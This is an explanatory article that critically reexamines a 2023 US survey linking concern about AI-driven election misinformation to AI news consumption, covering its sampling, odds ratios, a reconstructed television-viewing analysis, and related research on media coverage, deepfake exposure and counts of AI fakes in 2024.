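# The survey that linked fears of AI misinformation in the 2024 US election to news consumption

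## What the survey asked, and when

In a survey of 1,000 US adults in August 2023, 83.4% said they were concerned that artificial intelligence could spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025), a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, linked that concern to how often people followed news about AI, but found no link to whether they had used programs such as ChatGPT.

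The authors use "direct interaction" with AI to mean having tried a generative AI program, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The term does not include exposure, which is having seen or heard an AI fake (AI-generated or AI-altered content that could mislead people). The survey did not measure exposure, so it cannot show whether news coverage or contact with fakes does more to produce worry.

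### The setting

The survey took place less than nine months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). OpenAI introduced the chatbot as a free research preview to learn from users' feedback (OpenAI, 2022).

Warnings about the election soon followed. In May 2023, Associated Press reporters David Klepper and Ali Swenson collected scenarios from AI experts in *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters*, which KSL carried. One was an automated phone call in a candidate's voice telling people to vote on the wrong date.

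By then AI content had already appeared in the campaign, and Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023) lists several cases. In April the Republican National Committee released an ad with AI-generated pictures of imagined crises in a second Biden term. In May Donald Trump mocked his rival Ron DeSantis with a video that apparently used AI to mimic DeSantis's voice and several others. In June DeSantis's team mixed three apparently fake pictures of Trump hugging the public health official Anthony Fauci with three real photographs of the two men. The voices and the hugging pictures are deepfakes, AI fakes that imitate real people.

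On 16 August, the second day of the survey, the Federal Election Commission invited comments on a petition about deliberately deceptive AI in campaign advertisements, as Garr (2023) noted in *Comments sought on amending regulation to include deliberately deceptive Artificial Intelligence*.

### Two other polls

Other pollsters put similar questions to the public, though not similar enough to line up the percentages without reading the wording.

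AP-NORC (2023), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 adults from 19 to 23 October 2023. It asked whether AI would, on balance, "increase or decrease the spread of false or misleading information" at the coming election, or make little difference. Of those interviewed, 58% expected an increase, 34% not much difference and 6% a decrease. These answers are forecasts, and a person can expect more misinformation without worrying about it. AP-NORC's own summary, *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), nevertheless describes the 58% as concerned.

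The summary also reports a result relevant to the Northeastern study, that 66% of people more familiar with AI tools expected an increase, compared with 51% of other people. "Familiar" probably means having heard or read about the tools, rather than having used them. In the same poll, 46% had heard or read at least some about AI tools, and weighting the two results by that split gives the overall 58%. Splitting the sample by use instead (30% had tried a chatbot or an image generator) would give between 55% and 56%.

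Pew Research Center (2024) asked a question closer to the August 2023 one. Between 26 August and 2 September 2024, it asked 4,878 people how concerned they were that anyone trying to sway the election would make and spread false or misleading material about the candidates or their campaigns with AI. The answers were 30% extremely, 27% very, 25% somewhat, 5% not too and 1% not at all concerned, with 10% not sure. Pew's write-up, *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI*, leads with the top two answers, which total 57%. Yan and colleagues also count "somewhat", which would bring Pew's figure to 82%, almost the same as their 83%. Because the 57% and 83% figures use different cut-offs, comparing them doesn't show that concern fell over the year.

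### Who answered

Dynata, a market research firm, ran the survey online from 15 to 29 August 2023, as part of a larger study that also covered the United Kingdom and Canada. Northeastern University paid for the survey from internal funds. Dynata recruited 1,001 US citizens aged 18 or older. Yan and colleagues excluded from the analysis one person who declined to give an age group.

This was a non-random quota sample. In quota sampling, the recruiter sets targets for groups (so many women, so many Southerners) and takes willing participants until the groups are full. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being sampled, and people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from everyone else in ways the quotas don't cover, with comfort with technology an obvious concern here. AP-NORC and Pew instead used panels they had built by randomly sampling households or addresses, then weighted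 the answers so that people from under-represented groups counted for more. Their polls are still imperfect, and AP-NORC, for example, reports a cumulative response rate of 2.8%.

Yan and colleagues compare their sample with the 2020 census. Gender, race and region come out within a few points. Age, education and income fit less well:

| Group | Census, adults | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 65 or older | 19% | 10.8% |
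| Some college or associate degree | 31% | 50.0% |
| College graduate | 18% | 10.2% |
| Postgraduate | 10% | 4.7% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 38% | 26.3% |
| Household income of $150,000 or more | 14% | 19.5% |

Graduates and postgraduates make up 14.9% of the sample, compared with 28% of adults. The authors describe the excess of people with some college as slight, but it is 19 points. They report no weighting to correct these differences.

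The shortage of older people probably has little effect on the headline percentage, because concern was high in every age group. It is a bigger problem for the paper's result on television, which depends heavily on respondents aged 65 or older. There were only about 108 of them.

### The questions

The main question was "How concerned are you that AI could be used to spread misinformation" in the 2024 contest. Respondents could choose "not concerned at all", "somewhat concerned", "very concerned" or "don't know/not sure". The question's last word is "campaign" in the questionnaire but "election" in the article's methods section, which seems unlikely to matter much.

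The question's wording and its answer scale both push up the total reporting concern. "Could be used" describes a possibility, which is easier to worry about than a prediction. The scale also has no option between no concern and "somewhat", so people who are only slightly uneasy are left with "somewhat", whereas Pew offered them "not too concerned".

The question also left "misinformation" undefined. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Assess Origins of Public Concerns About AI*, reports that this was deliberate. Iyer interviewed John Wihbey, one of the four authors, who doubted that most respondents had a firm grasp of what AI-driven misinformation would be.

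For the analysis, Yan and colleagues combined the four answers into two categories. "Concerned" covers the 38.8% who chose "somewhat" and the 44.6% who chose "very". "Not concerned" covers the 9.5% with no concern and the 7.1% who did not know, reasoning that neither group had expressed any concern. This is defensible, but someone who never follows AI news may well answer "don't know" for lack of an opinion, and the analysis then counts them as not concerned.

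Yan and colleagues measured contact with AI by testing respondents' knowledge and asking about their tool use. They asked for the latest publicly available version of ChatGPT, and 21% correctly answered version 4. They also asked whether respondents had used ChatGPT, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) or another program to create text, and whether they had used DALL-E, Midjourney or another program to create images. They combined the answers about tool use into a single yes or no, and 34% had used at least one such program.

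AI news consumption also had two measures. People placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from "never" to "several times an hour", for how often they watched, read, heard or saw news about AI. About 77% put themselves at weekly or more. They then ticked the sources from which they got that news:

- TV and radio
- newspapers and magazines, in print or online
- social networks such as Facebook or Reddit
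- video platforms such as YouTube or TikTok
- podcasts
- blogs, Substacks or newsletters
- word of mouth
- none
- other

The article reports the "TV and radio" option as television, so a person who heard about AI only on the radio would count as a television viewer in the analysis. The answer also does not show how much television a person watched. The article has no separate category for blogs and newsletters, and the authors do not explain how they handled those answers.

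### Tool use and exposure

None of the published questions was about whether people had ever seen or heard an AI fake. The closest question in the wider survey was about confidence in telling human-made text and images from AI-made ones. The AI Literacy Lab's *How Americans see AI* (2023) reports that 52% said they lacked that confidence.

Tool use is a poor measure of exposure to political deepfakes. Someone who had never opened ChatGPT could have seen the pictures of Trump and Fauci in June 2023. A person who used it every day to tidy up emails might never have seen a political deepfake, or might have seen several and thought they were real.

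News consumption and exposure overlap. A television report about the Republican advertisement would probably show some of it, so a viewer could see its AI-generated pictures by watching the news. Part of what the survey recorded as following the news may therefore have been exposure, and there is no way to separate the two in the data.

### Fourteen months before the vote

Fieldwork ended more than 14 months before election day, 5 November 2024, and almost five months before the best-known AI fake of the campaign. On 21 January 2024, New Hampshire residents received automated calls in what appeared to be an AI clone of President Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary two days later and save their vote for November. In the state's first official notice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office told voters to disregard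 the message. In February the office traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation. Its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) cites an estimate by the monitoring service Nomorobo of between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

Yan and colleagues begin their discussion with the robocall and later mention AI-generated images of Taylor Swift that Trump shared. Both came after the survey, so no respondent could have had them in mind. The paper also says at one point that the survey measured perceptions "just before" the election, but its methods section dates the survey to August 2023. The survey recorded what people expected early on, when their likely reference points were a few campaign stunts and many warnings.

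### From poll to journal article

The 83% figure first appeared in October 2023, in the AI Literacy Lab's report on the whole survey. The lab was a new group at Northeastern, with Wihbey as co-chair and Garrett Morrow as research fellow. Its report describes the panel as nationally representative in age, gender, household income and race, and gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. That is roughly the textbook margin for a simple random sample of 1,000, but the survey did not use a simple random sample. The later article gives no such margin and calls the sampling non-random, and its census comparison contradicts the report's claim that the panel was representative in age and income.

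At that stage, nobody was attributing the concern to news coverage. In Northeastern University's *Most Americans are concerned about AI's impact on the 2024 presidential election*, a news story about the report, Wihbey connected the 83% with online platforms such as X and the lack of tools for detecting AI content. The lab's other co-chair, Rupal Patel, said that people who had spent time learning the technology had "a much more balanced view". Yan and colleagues later tested a similar idea. They asked about the use of AI tools because they expected people with experience of them to be less concerned.

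The analysis of where concern came from first appeared in *The Origin of Public Concerns over AI-Supercharging Misinformation* (2024), a preprint dated 27 August and posted before peer review. Its abstract still gives the number of respondents as 1,001. The journal received the manuscript on 15 August 2024, accepted it on 13 January 2025 and published it on 30 January, 17 months after the fieldwork and almost three months after the election.

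### Odds ratios, and the limits of asking once

Yan and colleagues give their main results as odds ratios. A group's odds of being concerned are the number of concerned people divided by the number of unconcerned people. Suppose that 80 out of 100 television viewers are concerned, and 75 out of 100 non-viewers. The odds are 80/20, or 4, for viewers and 75/25, or 3, for non-viewers. The odds ratio is 4/3, about 1.33, where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The share of concerned people is only five percentage points higher among viewers, so 1.33 does not mean that they are "33% more likely to be concerned". When most people in both groups are already concerned, an odds ratio that looks substantial can amount to a difference of a few percentage points.

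A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 people in each group, the interval around 1.33 runs from about 0.68 to 2.60. It includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, it runs from about 1.08 to 1.65, and the difference is significant.

The survey was cross-sectional, meaning each person answered once, so even a statistically significant association doesn't show what causes what. If people who often follow AI news are more concerned, the news may have worried them, or worried people may look for more news. A third factor, called a confounder, may also produce the association. Interest in politics, for example, could plausibly lead people both to follow the news and to worry about the election.

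## What the analysis found, and how strong it is

In response to the survey's main question, 834 people expressed worry and 166 did not. The regressions below compare the two groups to identify what set them apart.

### Four regressions

Yan and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the odds of being concerned while holding the other factors in the model constant. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, so a coefficient of 0.25 means an odds ratio of e^0.25, or about 1.28.

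They ran four models. The first contains education, age and whether the person had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The second adds tool use and knowing the latest version of ChatGPT. The third adds how often people followed AI news. The fourth drops that frequency and puts seven news sources in its place. Here are the results as odds ratios, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level:

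| Factor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education, per step | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Age, per age group | 1.11 | 1.14* | 1.15* | 1.11 |
| STEM background | 1.63 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Knew the ChatGPT version | | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tool use | | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| AI news frequency, per step | | | 1.28* | |
| Television | | | | 1.47* |
| Print | | | | 1.43 |
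| Podcasts | | | | 1.28 |
| Other sources | | | | 1.17 |
| Word of mouth | | | | 1.15 |
| Social media | | | | 1.14 |
| Video platforms | | | | 0.97 |

The best-supported result is for news frequency, with an odds ratio of 1.28 per step on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.46). If 80% of people at one point on the scale are concerned, their odds of concern are 80/20, or 4. One step up, the odds would be 4 × 1.28 = 5.12, which means about 84% would be concerned, or 82% to 85% using the ends of the interval. Three steps up, the figure would be about 89%.

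This arithmetic assumes that each step up the scale, from "never" to "several times an hour", multiplies the odds by the same amount. The published results don't show whether that is true. A sharp difference between people who never follow AI news and everybody else could also produce a positive coefficient. Still, the p-value is below .001, so chance alone would rarely produce an association this strong, even with a dozen other factors tested alongside it.

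Yan and colleagues use the phrase "contributes to rising concerns" in their heading for this finding. A survey taken once can't show what contributed to the concern or whether the concern was rising.

### Tool use and knowledge

The odds ratio for tool use was 1.04 (0.86 to 1.28). Yan and colleagues report that, contrary to their expectation, people who had used the tools tended to worry slightly more, though not significantly. Even that tendency is hard to see in the models, because the estimate falls below 1 when news frequency is added and returns to about 1 in the last model.

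The interval is also oddly narrow. The article describes tool use as a yes-or-no measure, with 34% answering yes. In a sample of 1,000 people, 83% of them concerned, such a measure should give an interval of roughly 0.73 to 1.48. Perhaps the model used a finer scale than the article describes, or there is an error. If the measure was yes-or-no, the data can't rule out an association with tool use as large as the one reported for television.

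People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT had odds of concern 0.66 times those of people who couldn't (interval 0.40 to 1.05). If 85% of those who couldn't name it were concerned, about 79% of those who could would be. The interval just includes 1, so the difference could be chance. But it also includes large reductions, and in the fourth model the coefficient for knowledge is nearly as large as television's, in the opposite direction (−0.33 against 0.38). The article's summary that knowledge and tool use had "little association with reduced concerns" is fair for tool use as estimated, but too confident for knowledge, because the survey was too small to show whether knowledge is associated with less concern.

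### Television, counted in people

About half the sample (51.2%) got AI news from television, and their odds ratio was 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) did not publish counts of these people, so the counts below are reconstructed from the size of each age group and the percentages by age in their *Supplementary information appendix*.

| Age | Viewers concerned | Others concerned | Gap in points |
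| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–24 | 43 of 49 | 74 of 94 | 9 |
| 25–34 | 57 of 70 | 77 of 96 | 1 |
| 35–44 | 66 of 79 | 92 of 116 | 4 |
| 45–54 | 107 of 124 | 69 of 89 | 9 |
| 55–64 | 102 of 113 | 54 of 62 | 3 |
| 65 or older | 70 of 77 | 23 of 31 | 17 |
| All | 445 of 512 (86.9%) | 389 of 488 (79.7%) | 7 |

The totals match the published 51.2% and 83.4%. The cell for non-viewers aged 25 to 34 matches only approximately, because 77 of 96 is 80.21% and the appendix lists 80.29%.

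Large majorities of both television viewers and non-viewers were concerned, but the share was about seven points higher among viewers. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.69, which falls to 1.47 after the model adjusts for demographics, knowledge, tool use and the other sources. Since 79.7% of non-viewers were concerned, the adjusted ratio implies a gap of between five and six points. The gap would be half a point at the lower end of the interval around that ratio and more than nine points at the upper end.

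The evidence for this gap is much weaker than the evidence for news frequency. The interval implies a p-value of about .035, and television was one of seven sources in the model. If none of the seven had a real association with concern, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant would be about 30%.

On this evidence, print readers and television viewers look alike. Print's coefficient is 0.36 and television's is 0.38, though only television's passes the 5% threshold. That doesn't show that television matters and newspapers don't, because a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other. The statistician Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, describes overlooking this as a common mistake in applied research. Here the two coefficients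 differ by 0.02, while television's interval implies a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.18.

The television model also leaves out overall news frequency. People who get AI news from television may get more AI news altogether, so the television measure may partly reflect how much they follow the news. Including both measures in one model would have tested this, but none of the four published models does. Yan and colleagues refer to "frequent TV news consumption" in their discussion, although respondents had only ticked a box for television and not reported how often they watched.

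### The over-65s

The article emphasises that the television gap was largest among people aged 65 or older. In that group the coefficient was 1.38, an odds ratio of about 4, with a p-value of .015.

Only 31 people in the group were non-viewers, and eight of them were not concerned. If the non-viewers had been as worried as the viewers, about three would have been unconcerned, so the finding depends on a difference of about five people. It is also the only significant result among six age groups. A simple correction for testing six groups divides the 5% threshold by six, to about .008, and the finding's p-value of .015 is above that.

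Another problem with treating older viewers as a special case is that Yan and colleagues don't publish a test of whether they differ significantly from the other groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, advises researchers to test for such differences rather than ask whether one subgroup reaches significance by itself, and that advice applies just as well to a survey. A rough test, using their coefficients and p-values to compare the over-65s with the average of the other five groups, gives a p-value of about .06. Older viewers may well be different, but the survey is too small to give much confidence that they are.

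The overall television gap doesn't depend on the over-65s. Without them, about 86% of viewers and 80% of non-viewers were concerned, a raw gap of six points.

Yan and colleagues name age as a possible confounder, because television viewers tended to be older, and they cite the large gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers over 65 as a sign of generational differences. But a gap can vary with age without being caused by it. If age explained the television result, viewers and non-viewers of the same age would be about equally concerned. In the reconstructed counts, viewers are more concerned in every age group, and averaging the gaps within groups gives about six points instead of seven, so age accounts for only a small part of the raw difference.

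### The people who did not know

The analysis counts 166 people as not concerned, but 71 of them (43%) answered "don't know". The apparent link between news and worry may therefore partly be a link between news and having an opinion.

Yan and colleagues justify this coding by saying that such answers often indicate low engagement or no clear opinion. They cite Jon Krosnick's 1991 work on the shortcuts people take in surveys, which include saying "don't know" instead of reporting an opinion. But someone who takes that shortcut may have a worry and not bother to report it, which counts against the coding.

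In *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Berent analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education and those who put little effort into answering were more likely to choose no-opinion options. Leaving those options out did not make the answers worse, which suggested that offering them can hide some meaningful opinions.

The 71 could account for the whole difference in concern between television viewers and non-viewers. If 16 of them were viewers and 55 were not, they would make up 3% of viewers and 11% of non-viewers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 90% in both groups would then be concerned. This split is only an illustration, but the published tables don't rule it out. The authors have put their data on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers could rerun the models without the 71.

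They could also compare the 446 people who were very concerned with the 388 who were somewhat concerned. Yan and colleagues merged the two groups because they wanted to study how common concern was, rather than how strong. If following the news goes with greater worry, the very concerned group should follow it more. This comparison would avoid the "don't know" problem.

### What else could explain the association

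The models adjust for three demographic factors, so other differences between people who follow AI news and people who don't could still contribute to the link. Interest in politics and a habit of following all kinds of news are obvious candidates. Someone who already distrusts elections might also be more likely both to read about AI and to worry about its effect on elections. The models include none of these factors, and the published questions don't cover party affiliation either.

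Of the variables the analysis left out, party is probably the least troublesome. A confounder can create the association only if it is related to both news consumption and concern, and Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned in 2024. Pew's finding came from a different survey a year later, but it gives no reason to expect a large party effect.

The omission of gender from the models is more puzzling, because the survey recorded it. In the same data, the AI Literacy Lab found that 36.5% of men and 22.2% of women said media reports about AI made them optimistic about the future. If women were also more worried about election misinformation, and men followed AI news more, leaving gender out would make the news association look weaker than it is.

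Yan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their survey captured one moment, and opinion about AI changes quickly. They did not measure whether television coverage of AI was negative, and they suspect that negative coverage was common in other media too. They suggest that concern came from worries about election integrity, fear of AI's disruptive potential and sensationalised reporting, but this is an interpretation, since none of the four models includes a measure of any of these.

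They also note that people report their own media use inaccurately. Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared surveys with audience estimates from the ratings company Nielsen and found that people severely overstated how much television news they watched. Parry and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, found that people's reports of their digital media use rarely reflect logged use accurately.

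If these errors were random, they would usually make an association look weaker, but errors that differ between groups can create one. *Improving media effects research through better measurement* attributes the overstatement mainly to imperfect memory and faulty guesswork, and warns that apparent media effects may come from differences in how accurately people report. In the August 2023 survey, a worried person might remember, and therefore report, more stories about AI than an indifferent person who had seen just as many. The association would then appear without any difference in viewing.

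### Mean world syndrome

Yan and colleagues interpret the television result by comparing it with "mean world syndrome", the tendency of heavy television viewers to see the world as more dangerous than lighter viewers do. The term comes from the communication researcher George Gerbner and colleagues. Jamieson and Romer (2014) recount in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* that Gerbner's group found heavy viewers overestimated how common violence was and were more likely to say they would be afraid to walk alone at night in their neighbourhood. Gerbner's explanation, cultivation theory, is that years of violent programming shape people's picture of reality.

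The preprint coined a name for the AI version. Iyer reported it as "mean AI syndrome", in which television presenters hype the threat and the public echoes them. The published article drops the name and adds that the study found no direct evidence of negative bias in television's coverage of AI.

The television effect in the AI survey is small, but its size is typical of cultivation research. Expressed as a simple correlation, the reconstructed television gap is about 0.10. In *Television, Continuity, and Change*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) combined 406 independent samples from five decades of this research and found an average effect of 0.107.

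But cultivation research has long faced the same objection as the AI survey. According to Jamieson and Romer, Hughes and Hirsch reanalysed Gerbner's surveys in the early 1980s and found that the effects disappeared once they controlled for demographics. A study in Toronto found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once the researchers allowed for crime in people's neighbourhoods. People in dangerous areas had good reason to be afraid, and they also watched more television. A later review found a small average effect, but this didn't settle the dispute because nearly all the studies it covered were cross-sectional.

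Jamieson and Romer tried to get around this by comparing changes over time in the violence of popular American dramas, from 1972 to 2010, with yearly Gallup polls. In years when the dramas were more violent than the trend, more people feared walking at night, even after accounting for the national crime rate. Yet people were no more likely to think that local crime had risen. Television violence seemed to go with fear without changing beliefs about how dangerous the world was. The 2023 survey question, about how "concerned" people were by something AI "could" do, can't separate fear from a change in beliefs. A viewer might have come to expect more AI misinformation, or might have felt uneasy after a report without expecting more.

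## What other evidence says about coverage and exposure

The August 2023 survey did not measure the content of news about AI or people's exposure to AI fakes. Other researchers have studied each of these separately.

### What the news was like

Coverage of AI grew sharply in the months before the survey. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including those of CNN, Fox News and the BBC. The articles cover the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it, ending in May 2023. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, about six times as many, although the researchers report a tenfold increase in their abstract. The actual increase may be smaller, because they found the articles through Google,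 which may favour recent results.

They measured tone using software that tags each sentence by the kinds of situation it describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related tag rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other tags. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped against the danger.

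Multiplying the monthly number of AI articles by the share with danger-related language gives about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been about 317, so most of the increase came from more articles about AI and a smaller part from a change in tone. Someone whose news habits stayed the same would have come across many more warnings.

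Most of those warnings were probably not about elections. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift to stories about fraud and abuse, such as exam cheating and sophisticated scam emails, and to vague talk of AI's dangers. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) plot the share of stories in about 1,500 English-language media sources that contain "AI", "elections" and "threat". That share rose after 2022 and declined shortly before their data ended in May 2025. The measure is crude because it would also count a story arguing that AI was no threat to elections.

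Other studies differ on how negative the coverage was overall. Simon and Altay say that coverage of generative AI has often been negative, citing work by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues. But *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, which covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, found a trend towards cautious optimism in the two years after ChatGPT's release, with more scepticism in Western media. These results can all be true, because coverage can be hopeful on average and still contain many warnings.

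None of these studies analysed television broadcasts. The first includes CNN and Fox News, but only the text on their websites. The studies therefore can't show whether television viewers in 2023 heard more alarming things about AI than newspaper readers did, and the survey's television result is hard to interpret without knowing that.

### Matching people to the articles they could have read

Even very negative coverage may not change anyone's mind. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues tested this in the Netherlands for *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), surveying the same people several times during 2023 and analysing 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news titles.

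The researchers estimated each person's exposure to the coverage from how many days a week the person used each outlet and how many articles about ChatGPT that outlet had published in the four weeks before each survey round. To test effects on attitudes, they also weighted the articles by tone. Their models of attitudes included each person's previous answer, so the results show how attitudes changed between rounds.

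People who were exposed to more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 45% of those whose exposure was one standard deviation below the mean would hear of it by the next round, compared with 54% of those one standard deviation above. But exposure did not significantly affect how large an impact people expected ChatGPT to have on society, or whether they expected that impact to be good or bad. Opinions became slightly more positive over the year.

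This pattern fits the possibility that the American survey's "don't know" answers explain part of its link between news and concern.

The Dutch result is still weak evidence about American television. Dubèl and colleagues asked about ChatGPT's effect on society in general, a much broader subject than election misinformation. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the Dutch coverage fell during the study, so readers may not have seen much alarming coverage. The content analysis also left out television. The researchers asked people how much television news they watched, but used the answers only as a control.

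### Telling people about deceptive AI

Experiments can establish the direction of cause and effect because researchers randomly choose who gets the information. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports two experiments run in the United States in June 2024, after an April survey in which people were especially critical of deceptive uses of AI.

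The first experiment had 1,985 participants in four groups of almost 500. One group learned about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, another about using it to reach voters, and another about using it for internal work such as drafting content. The control group got no information. Learning about deception increased support for stricter regulation of AI, including a ban on developing it.

The second experiment tested whether parties lose favourability when people learn that they used AI deceptively. It had 4,451 participants, split almost equally between Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some learned of deceptive uses of AI by Democrats, some learned of deceptive uses by Republicans, and the rest got no information. The responsible party's favourability did not fall significantly among its supporters or its opponents.

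These experiments show that people can change their views on AI after being told about deception, without seeing any. That makes it more plausible that news reports raised concern in 2023. However, support for regulation is a different outcome from worry about misinformation. Participants also received the information and answered questions in the same survey, whereas a television viewer might see a report among many others and answer a pollster weeks later.

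Seeing fakes can change attitudes too. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people find all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. Participants, including those who saw only authentic material, also became less confident that they could tell real media from fake.

Experiments support both routes but don't show which matters more. To compare them, researchers could randomly assign people to see either a news report about AI fakes or the fakes themselves, then ask both groups how concerned they are.

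### People who say they have seen fakes

Several later polls did ask about exposure, and many respondents reported it. MacKenzie's *Polling shows most voters say they've been exposed to AI misinformation* reports that 55% of 2,001 registered voters polled from 16 to 19 October 2024 said they had been exposed to AI-generated fake information during the presidential election. Morning Consult ran the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites another 2024 survey, in which 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content in their feeds.

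*43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll that Scripps News ran with Talker Research during the 2026 midterm campaign. Another copy of the story, also dated 14 October, has 40% in its headline. The 43% figure is the better one to use because Scripps last changed that copy at 13:22 UTC and the 40% copy at 12:09.

Bohan Zhang and colleagues came closest to supplying what the 2023 research was missing, with an online survey of about 1,200 US citizens before the 2024 election. In notes on their conference talk, *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism*, Bruns (2026) reports that people who said they had more exposure to AI disinformation also thought it was more widespread. That belief was associated with greater political cynicism, which was associated with refusing to accept election results. The notes don't include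 effect sizes.

This does not show that exposure causes worry, because thinking that fakes are widespread is not the same as being worried about them. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who believes that fakes are everywhere will suspect more of what they see and then report more exposure.

Self-reported exposure also depends on people recognising fakes, which they often can't do. Someone who believed a fake and never found out won't report seeing it. The 43% in the Scripps poll can include only people who later realised, or thought they had realised, that an ad had fooled them.

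People also mistake real material for fakes. During the 2024 campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that thousands of people were there and that the plane was angled away from them. Anyone who believed the claim could have told a pollster that they had seen an AI fake.

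Even trained people disagree about which posts are AI-generated. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied misleading posts on X to which users had attached Community Notes, short explanations of what is wrong with a post. They used a language model to flag posts whose notes referred to AI-generated content. Three research assistants, who could see the notes, then checked 400 of the posts. On average, they judged 75% of the flagged posts and 22% of the others to be AI-generated. Their agreement with each other was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

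Suppose the model was always right, 5% of misleading posts contained AI content, and ordinary users judged posts as the assistants did. Those users would think about 25% of the misleading posts were AI-generated, and would be wrong about most of those. They would probably do worse than the assistants, since they often see a post before anyone has written a note.

### How many fakes there were in 2024

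Counts of AI fakes don't depend on what people remember seeing, and most of those from the 2024 elections are low. Simon and Altay bring together many of them. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, tracked misinformation about the US election. Meta reported on its own platforms worldwide, and the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reported on its own work. In India, Garimella and Chauchard examined messages that had gone viral on WhatsApp. The table adds the study of X:

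| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Literacy Project | Examples of US election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 91,452 misleading posts on X | 5.0% |

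The last figure covers posts on all subjects, in more than 60 languages, from January 2023 to January 2025. The paper reports it as 5.06%, but its count of 4,577 AI posts gives 5.0%.

The News Literacy Project found that the most common trick by far was taking a real picture, quotation or other item out of context, which doesn't require AI.

These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, so they are likely to miss the most convincing ones. The figure for X also depends heavily on the language model's classifications. If the research assistants were right wherever their labels differed from the model's, the AI share would be about 25%. The assistants agreed with each other so little that neither figure is reliable, though the other counts make the lower one more believable.

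A small share of items can also reach a lot of people. The New Hampshire robocall would count as one item in a list of misinformation, even though it went to thousands of phones. On X, AI-generated posts were significantly more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, so their share of views may have been higher than their share of posts. The polls and the counts are therefore consistent, because if one fake picture becomes famous, most voters can truthfully say they have seen an AI fake even if there were hardly any that year.

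### Whether the fears were overblown

Simon and Altay cite more than the low counts in arguing that people greatly overestimated the danger to elections. They think the main obstacle to spreading misinformation is getting people to pay attention to it, and that generative AI does little to help with that. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out because it suits what they already believe, and plenty was available before ChatGPT. Better quality also adds little when a crude fake or a plain lie is already effective.

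They also point out that votes are hard to change by any method. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another study, campaigners showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

Simon and Altay suggest that the fears are so common because of the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that others are easier to influence than they are. A respondent in August 2023 could have been concerned for this reason without having followed any AI news or seen a fake. The survey didn't ask people how gullible they thought other voters were, so it can't test this explanation.

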